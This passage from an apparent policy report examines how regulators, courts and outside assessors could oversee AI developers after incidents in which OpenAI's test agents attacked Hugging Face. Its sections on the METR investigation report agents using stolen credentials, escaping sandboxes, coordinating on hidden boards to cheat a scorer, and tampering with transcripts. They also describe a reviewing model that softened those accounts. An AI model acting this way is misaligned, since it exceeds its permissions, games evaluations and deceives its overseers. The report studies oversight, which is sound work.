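Rite Aid also had to obtain an initial outside assessment and another every two years, and give the assessor relevant material, according to the law firm Baker Botts. These assessments covered information security, not the faulty AI, which the FTC banned. For any other biometric system, Rite Aid itself had to do the testing that the order required. An order requiring outside review of AI testing would need to name the testing programme as the thing to assess, and assessors would have few accepted standards to apply.

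### The FTC's investigation of AI developers

The FTC is investigating the AI industry, and its inquiry extends to METR, the evaluator that examined the Hugging Face attack. Capelouto and Gold (2026), in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*, reported on 30 September that the inquiry had begun earlier in the year. Companies could become more guarded with an evaluator that may have to give its notes to a federal agency.

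Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the FTC's formal demands for documents. According to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026), the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each on 14 October, asking about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of 4 November it had announced no formal action against either company.

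The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case. A case over the intrusion itself would be harder to fit into its powers, because an unfair practice must cause consumers substantial injury that they could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The main known victims of the attack were organisations. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that reviews of the logs showed the systems following instructions and not acting on their own. If he means the companies' instructions, the companies are easier to blame, but his description is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's and METR's accounts, in which agents took forbidden routes to a goal they had been given.

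### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission direct authority over providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task. The Commission exercises this authority through its AI Office. The enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and three articles of the Act set out the steps for using them.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the technical and safety documents that the Act requires a developer to keep, and any further information the Commission needs to judge compliance. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can ask the Commission to make a demand when the panel needs information for its work. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each demand and set a deadline.

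Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, which means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. These experts answer to the Commission, so they do not depend on the company for their next contract. But the article covers access to a model and does not provide for interviewing staff or visiting offices. An expert trying to learn why OpenAI's managers missed the warnings in May and June would have to rely on documents obtained under Article 91.

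Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one or refuses access. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter, much as an American court enters a consent decree. Such commitments could include a monitor, although the article does not require one.

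The Commission has so far used only the first of these powers. It sent its first requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' intrusions. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly not until January, and that fines can reach 3 per cent of annual sales. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

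*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports a dispute over whether the Act applies to these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during testing, but begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face (Punto Informatico, *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which gives the official's reading some support. But the Act defines that as testing a system for its intended purpose, which describes a planned trial better than an escape.

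The Commission has a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, than over the unreleased research model. It would also struggle to use Article 93 against the research model, because a company cannot withdraw a product it never put on the market.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has a better procedure for checking that companies fix violations. Article 75 applies after the Commission has found that a very large platform or search engine broke the special rules for services of that size. The company must draw up an action plan that includes an independent audit of whether it carries out the plan's other measures. The plan names the auditor and sets out the audit's method and timing. A board of national regulators has a month to give an opinion on the plan, and the Commission then has another month to decide whether it is good enough. The company later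 sends the Commission the audit report.

The Commission started the procedure in Article 75 of the Digital Services Act against X, formerly Twitter, in December 2025, when it fined the company €120 million and ordered a plan to fix its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. An Article 75 auditor is close to a monitor because the auditor starts from a known failure and reports to the regulator on the repair. The AI Act would be stronger if Article 93 also required such an audit. Currently, the Commission would have to negotiate for one.

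### The British skilled-person review

British financial regulators have long been able to demand a report from an outside expert, called a skilled person. Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the regulator can require a firm to appoint someone the regulator has nominated or approved, or can appoint the expert itself. In both cases the firm pays, while the regulator sets the questions and receives the report. The firm's suppliers and advisers have a duty to help the expert.

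The regulator can order a review without court approval or proof of a violation, so it can send in a reviewer while the facts are still unclear. At that stage, an American plaintiff would be arguing over subpoenas. These reviews can still take years. In January 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority ordered a skilled-person review of how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling business customers, and the report took until September 2016. The regulator declined to publish it in full, but a parliamentary committee did so in 2018.

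Section 104 of the Online Safety Act 2023 gives a similar power to Ofcom, which regulates online services in Britain. Ofcom can order a review by a skilled person to help it assess a possible breach, or to understand the risk of one and how to reduce it. The company must pay the reviewer directly, and its staff must give whatever help the reviewer reasonably needs.

Neither law was designed for AI testing. The first covers financial firms, and the second covers services such as social media and search engines, so an AI developer's experiments on its own computers fall outside both. The skilled-person review is still a good model for AI law, because a regulator could use it within days of a loss-of-control incident and choose an expert suited to the failure, without spending public money.

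### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American state law written for the most powerful AI models. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and say how far outsiders took part in assessing each new model. The law does not require outside review after an incident. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them.

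The definition of an incident is also narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there is no sign that the Hugging Face attack hurt anyone. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law defines that as a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also qualify, if it does so outside a test designed to elicit the deception and the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified some transcripts during a test of hacking, so the state could argue that this clause applied, though it would be difficult. California's suit makes no separate claim under SB 53.

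New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It too relies on the developer's report rather than an outside review. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois has also passed a law, SB 315, on frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) groups it with the California and New York statutes. The summary explains a federal bill that would override the parts of such state laws that cover transparency, third-party audits and incident reports.

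Two California bills from 2025 were meant to create a market for outside reviewers. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by their models. Certification was voluntary, so an incident would not by itself have triggered an outside review, and the developers most in need of review could have chosen not to seek it. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given the public a way to report their misconduct, but it would not have obliged anyone to hire an auditor.

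### Cruise and the limits of a company's own report

The case of Cruise, a driverless taxi company that General Motors owned, shows the weakness of relying on a company's report. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

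Cruise already had to report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Its early reports described the first impact but left out the dragging. When company representatives met officials the next day, they tried to play the full video and relied on it to convey what had happened. Connection problems interrupted some showings, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before those meetings. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had intended to deceive them.

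California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department accused Cruise of misrepresenting the safety of its technology and said the company had not shown it the dragging footage at first, which Cruise disputed. The suspension took effect immediately, without a trial. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars across the country. AI developers need no comparable permit to test an agent, so no state official could have stopped OpenAI's tests in the same way.

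Almost a year later, in September 2024, Cruise agreed to a consent order with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, that included a $1.5 million fine. The order was to last two years, with an option for a third. Cruise had to submit a plan for reporting crashes properly, meet the agency regularly, and disclose its vehicles' mileage, software changes and traffic violations. In November the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, it paid $500,000 and promised to improve its safety compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year.

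Neither agreement installed an outside monitor, so the company reported on its own reform even though it had left the central fact out of its crash reports. NHTSA could check some of the reports on reform against police records and complaints from the public. A regulator of AI testing would lack that advantage because few outsiders see what happens on a developer's internal network.

The reporting duties were never fully tested because General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, less than three months after the NHTSA order, and absorbed Cruise's remaining work in early 2025. The order's basic two-year term ran to the autumn of 2026, and the prosecutors' agreement was due to last until late 2027.

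### Whether Congress will change the rules

The leading bill in Congress would require much more than reporting. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees on 23 July. According to Trahan's office's summary of the bill as introduced, developers would report critical safety incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department. Loss of control would count as an incident even if it injured no one, whereas California requires an injury.

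Large developers would also have to undergo a yearly audit. The largest, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would have to retain a federally licensed "independent verification organisation". The verifier could see unredacted records at any time, so an outsider would already have access when an incident occurred. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

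The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding of danger. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. These orders could stop work even on models that a company uses only internally, but the threshold is high. "Catastrophic" means a foreseeable risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. After an attack like the one on Hugging Face, OpenAI could argue that no harm on that scale was foreseeable.

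The July version of the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" on 19 November, under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. The full revised text was not public as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

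Federal officials have also tried to override state AI laws without an act of Congress. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, and in July 2026 the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that federal rules displace some of them. Neither the order nor the proposed statement had led to a court ruling against a state AI law by the end of November.

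A federal law looks unlikely soon. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the bill must be reintroduced if it has not passed by then, and President Trump could veto a new version. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, and Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, both doubted that a comprehensive law would pass within a year. Fiefia said that his state was considering mandatory audits and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, wanted lawmakers to decide first what an AI audit would measure. Facebook's early assessments support both concerns, since the company chose its assessor and was assessed against its own list of controls.

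## Outside investigators and embedded assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI invited the outsiders who have worked inside the company since the Hugging Face attack. It agreed to an investigation within weeks of the attack, long before any court could have ordered one. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions, but OpenAI chose the period the investigation would cover and kept the right to redact the results.

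### How METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, who worked under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company told the public about the attack, and began work on its premises that evening. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis.

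OpenAI had planned for the investigators to spend two days on site, but they spent six. The company invited them back on 5 and 6 August to resolve their questions about the data, and again on 15 and 16 August to fill the gaps they had reported. On the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This sample provided little evidence about agents that saw the message board but did not join the attack. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them repeats, from a search for any agent that had used the main board. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts in all, with the original chains of thought.

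They also had a copy of the message board. Its roughly 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files, because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves and had to ask for each dataset. They also could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers. They therefore could not change the model's circumstances and observe its response, which is the most direct way to learn why it behaved as it did.

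The three investigators had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that a model processes). This was too much for them to read, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5 per cent of the attackers. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators spot-checked what they could. One agent missed a large amount of data when drafting a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

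Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-sounding description. Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and a second Sol agent, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first had been too harsh. METR noticed no outright lies but could not rule them out. With more time, people could have read more of the transcripts, and METR thinks they would have avoided most of these errors. A model from another developer might also have been a useful check, but using one would probably have meant sending OpenAI's transcripts to a rival.

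### What the investigators found

The investigators found that the agents' main motive was to find clues about the scorer. They also pieced together how hundreds of agents came to work on the same problem. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE followed by a suffix that OpenAI redacted, issued roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agent runs had received work that traced back to it. It appointed recruiters, which looked for agents with little of their budget left and pressed them to sacrifice their own tasks for the group. Some agents volunteered to crash the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether Artifactory would then load an easier version of it.

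After one agent found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90 per cent took part. Their chains of thought show that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

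This is useful evidence for anyone checking OpenAI's repairs. Tests of single agents could miss the problem, because a model might behave well alone and still go along with a group. One OpenAI researcher also told the investigators that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted one another's instructions. The investigators had no authority to look into this further.

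At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. In the cases the investigators saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, not people. This is mildly reassuring, but the investigators read the underlying reasoning mostly through Sol's summaries.

The investigators' counts are more reliable than their explanation of the agents' motives. To test how complete their data was, they took 100 random messages and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. The missing activity is unlikely to change the finding that about 700 agents took part. Explaining why the agents took part required judgement about very long texts, and Sol's charitable readings could have affected that explanation.

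### What they could not establish

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July or later. Agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July, but both fell outside the scope. All seven agreed questions were about the agents and the exercise they had been set, not why staff had let the tests continue after earlier warnings.

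The Decoder reported that in late July METR had called on developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR proposed asking whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement with OpenAI left out all three questions, including the one about training, which a company most needs answered to prevent a repeat.

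OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the published report, apart from the broad scope and terms of the work. As a safeguard, METR stated at the top of the report whether important information was missing without explanation, and it reported that none was. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought. OpenAI cited intellectual property and allowed 30 of them in the public version, so METR paraphrased others.

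METR wrote in a footnote that its work depends on good relations with AI companies. It said it knew a report could discourage them from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. METR stands by its conclusions, and its openness about the pressure is a reason to trust them, but another investigator might feel the same pressure and not mention it. METR also did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, so it could not object beforehand to how the company used its findings.

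METR took on Anthropic's incidents as well. According to Tom's Guide, that investigation was still under way in early October.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later OpenAI published principles for these assessments. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is managing the risks of an activity well enough, and it states the assumptions and remaining doubts. Assessors would check whether the evidence in a safety case was sound, whether staff had kept to its conditions, and whether training rewarded deception. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication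 and could request redactions.

OpenAI had already tried a form of embedded assessment. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The researchers could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary, a stricter term than METR accepted for its report on the attack. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes.

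On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI announced its first formal group of embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave; and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Apollo and Transluce published their own descriptions of the terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, respectively. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's terms for all four.

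| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Monitor and debug training runs by studying models' internal workings |
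| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | Unclear; the first phase covers one run | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Unclear |
| Access | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring records | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety case documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
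| Staff they may speak to | Employees OpenAI approves; Apollo can suggest names | None listed | Researchers OpenAI approves | Unclear; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings |
| Grounds for withholding information | Technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable | Undefined "safety arrangements" | Anything outside the material agreed in advance | Unclear |
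| Right to publish | Two reports, with an explanation of how redactions affect them | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | Findings, except results about models used only inside OpenAI | Findings as the work proceeds, after redaction |

Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Its first report will cover whether training rewards subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine controls on itself or its successors. Its second will cover testing, internal use and whether a model's reasoning would reveal such attempts. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI will let Apollo question unfinished versions of models and see how training scored their behaviour.

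Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. This is much better than the summer arrangement, because readers will at least learn that something is missing. But OpenAI still has a say over testimony about its own conduct, which can be hard to confirm from documents.

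The restriction on what Transluce can tell the public about internal models could matter more than its short stay, because the restriction would cover a model like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found that OpenAI's tests had missed similar behaviour in another internal model, it could tell OpenAI but not the public.

METR can choose what to look for within its one training run and design its own searches and experiments. This gives it a real chance of finding failures that nobody at OpenAI has thought of. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a broader review of the company's monitoring system, but they had not settled the review's scope by the time of the announcement.

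Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, so its role is closer to a contractor's than an assessor's, as thezvi also points out. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which suggests some independence. Even so, a team that helps fix a model would be an awkward choice to judge whether the fix was good enough.

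### The dispute over employee-like access

Many safety researchers said the November terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with something embarrassing to report would therefore probably not contact Apollo.

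OpenAI had recently fired three employees who worked on safety, which gave staff another reason to be cautious. thezvi says the ostensible reason was that they shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised publicly. The published terms support them on the main point, although former employees in a dispute with the company are not neutral witnesses.

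Other critics focused on OpenAI's control over the assessments. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo has four claims to test, including that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A search limited to selected models and periods could disprove this claim but not confirm it.

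OpenAI told Boise State Public Radio that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI is offering some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

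The reply is partly reasonable. A company has grounds to start carefully when it gives outsiders access to its most valuable secrets, and the Transluce agreement envisages broader access in 2027. The lack of industry standards is a weaker excuse for missing this promise, because the standard in Altman's pledge was what OpenAI's employees can see, which OpenAI already knows.

According to Mother Jones, METR had proposed in October a way to thoroughly assess the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's agents. Independent researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the training code and the company's simulation tools. This access is narrower than everything an employee can see, because it is tied to the question under study, so it would have been an easier promise for OpenAI to keep.

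The November agreement gives METR access to a single run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR's proposal, which was for a broad survey of misaligned behaviour. METR had also asked to analyse incidents inside the company, giving Hugging Face as its example. A survey could show whether the behaviour behind the attack appears in other models, or has faded since OpenAI changed its training, but examining one run cannot settle either point, however good the access.

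### Anthropic's agreement with Accenture

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic says its evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. As described, this access is much broader than what OpenAI has offered, and it is not limited to one training run or set of tests.

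Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic are the problem. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. They have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. According to Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developers they assess. Accenture does not meet that standard, and a critical report on Anthropic could damage a product line that Accenture helps to sell.

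Anthropic accepts that the industry has not settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is discussing pilots in which nonprofits would use their own money. These would come closer to meeting the letter's standard, though it is hard for even an unpaid evaluator to be independent of a developer. METR's investigation at OpenAI depended on free computing from OpenAI, and few nonprofits could pay for that much computing for months. METR's assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 was also unpaid, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text.

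So far Anthropic has promised broad access to Accenture, which has a clear conflict of interest, while OpenAI has given narrower access to groups that look more independent, with the possible exception of Goodfire. Neither company has combined broad access with independence. Anthropic could do so by giving its nonprofit evaluators the same access it has promised Accenture and letting them publish separately.

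### What the White House accord adds

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Trump called the accord morally binding.

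The accord has no legal force. Congress did not pass it, no agency issued it as a rule, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. A company that falsely told the public it was complying might face a deception claim from the FTC or a state. That claim would concern the false statement, so a company could avoid it by saying openly that it no longer followed the accord.

The accord may also have lowered expectations. ITPro reports that OpenAI presented its November programme as supporting its commitments under the accord, which include independent assessments of its safety controls. thezvi finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge. An auditor can assess safety controls without reading Slack or talking freely to staff, so OpenAI could honour the accord while breaking the pledge it made 17 days earlier.

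### What an imposed monitor could do that these outsiders cannot

None of the four assessors at OpenAI is responsible for checking whether the company has made the repairs it announced after the Hugging Face attack. Their work may cover some of those repairs, especially if METR reviews the monitoring system again. But an external monitor would test each promised change. It would also check again after a fix, which METR and Redwood did not do after the summer exercise.

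A monitor under a court order could also ask the judge to make OpenAI hand over data it had not provided. METR and Redwood got their most complete data on the third visit, 17 days after they started, because OpenAI chose to invite them back. If the company had stopped after the first two days, they would have had to publish what they could from the 285 transcripts it had selected. The order could also bar OpenAI from punishing employees who speak to the monitor, and give the judge an unredacted report even if the public version had to be redacted.

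Compulsory monitoring has drawbacks. METR and Redwood were inside OpenAI about two weeks after the attack ended, whereas California did not file its lawsuit until November. METR also found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, and they might have been less so with lawyers present. A judge who appointed a monitor would therefore do well to keep the voluntary assessors in place and order OpenAI to give the monitor the assessors' full reports, including the parts withheld from the public.

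## Setting the monitor's mandate, selection and pay

A monitor's written terms determine much of what it can find. A company that accepts a monitor reluctantly will contest whatever the terms leave open, so a court order or settlement should cover nine matters before the work starts.

| Clause | What it settles | A possible term for OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which failures and repairs the monitor examines | The causes of the Hugging Face attack and the repairs OpenAI promised |
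| Period | Which events the monitor may look into | May 2026, when staff first saw an agent using a message board, to the end of the monitorship |
| Access | Which records, systems and people the monitor can reach | Transcripts, alert records, test environments and any employee with relevant knowledge |
| Staff | What skills the team needs and which conflicts rule someone out | Security engineers and AI researchers as well as lawyers |
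| Budget | Hourly rates, the total, and who approves them | A yearly limit that the judge sets after hearing both sides |
| Reports | Who receives them and how often | Full reports to the judge and the state, with a redacted version for the public |
| Disputes | Who rules on objections and how fast | Ten days to object, then a quick decision by the judge or a referee |
| Removal | Who can dismiss the monitor and on what grounds | Only the judge, for a conflict of interest, misconduct or poor work |
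| End date | When the job finishes and what would extend it | Two years, plus a third if promised repairs are unfinished |

The clause that sets the period a monitor may examine is easy to overlook. A monitor limited to the dates OpenAI set for METR's investigation, for example, could not ask how long the company had known that its agents were communicating with one another.

### A narrow and a broad mandate for OpenAI

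If an order required the monitor only to check that OpenAI had fixed its test environment, the monitor would try to reach the live internet from inside a sandbox, look for places where agents could leave one another messages, and check whether the stolen credentials still worked. Most of these checks have a yes-or-no answer, so the monitor could report within weeks and a judge could enforce the result. If the mandate had also included OpenAI's list of locked-away models, the monitor might have found the checkpoint that the company overlooked until 29 July.

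This monitor could have caught the DNS route before the September escape if the order had banned all live internet access, but not if it had only required repairs to Artifactory.

Under either version, the monitor would have no reason to examine the human part of the failure, including why staff let the tests continue after the June alert and why OpenAI's scoring had sometimes rewarded cheating. OpenAI could pass every check and still let tests continue after the next alert.

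Under a broad mandate, the monitor would investigate why OpenAI missed the warnings. It would need interviews and internal messages to trace each warning through the company and establish who saw the message board in late May, whom they told, and why the leaders handling the outage on 4 July did not know what it was. The monitor might discover that nobody was responsible for connecting reports from different teams, which no test of the network could reveal.

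The broad inquiry has weaknesses too. A team of skilled interviewers could explain the breakdown correctly and still miss a technical flaw in the sandboxes. The inquiry's findings would be judgements that OpenAI could dispute, and it would have no obvious end point. OpenAI might also withhold CrowdStrike's work, arguing that the firm was assisting its lawyers.

A sensible order would include both tasks on different terms. The technical checks would continue for the whole monitorship. The inquiry into the warnings would have a list of questions and a deadline of perhaps six months, after which the monitor would check whether the resulting changes worked. These limits would also make the order easier to defend against the objection that the monitor had become a roving investigator.

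### Apple's dispute with its monitor

Apple's e-books case shows the risk of an order that leaves too much unspecified. In 2013 Denise Cote, a federal judge in New York, found that Apple had helped five large publishers conspire to raise e-book prices. The federal government and the states suing alongside it first proposed a monitor for ten years, according to Cote's January 2014 opinion in *United States v. Apple*. She set the term at two years, with an option to extend.

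According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Apple Inc* (2015), a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers New York, Judge Cote ordered Apple to adopt policies and training on antitrust law and ordered that a monitor review them. The plaintiffs nominated Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Justice Department, and she appointed him on 16 October 2013. Apple could object to the plaintiffs' candidates but needed the plaintiffs' agreement to suggest its own.

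The order required the monitor, Bromwich, to assess Apple's policies as they stood 90 days after his appointment, and Apple took this to mean that he had to wait until January. But Bromwich had gathered from private conversations with the judge that she wanted a fast start, and six days after his appointment he asked to interview board members. Apple complained in a letter to the plaintiffs that he wanted to see the entire board and executive team, along with other senior executives. By the sixteenth day he was accusing the company of stalling. He then wrote to Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and its directors, urging them to deal with him without their outside lawyers.

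Bromwich's fees made things worse. He proposed to charge $1,265 an hour, including a 15 per cent administrative fee, and $1,025 an hour for a second lawyer who had the knowledge of antitrust law that he lacked. His bill for the first two weeks was more than $138,000. When Apple complained, he replied that he set the fees, subject to the plaintiffs' approval. The two sides later agreed in mediation on $1,000 an hour.

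When Apple asked to suspend the order, the plaintiffs opposed the request with a sworn statement from Bromwich. Apple then asked Cote to disqualify him, and she refused in January 2014. The Second Circuit upheld her decision in May 2015, though it disapproved of the way the plaintiffs had filed the statement. The court also called the fee arrangement "a machine for making conflict, hostility and unhealthy appearances".

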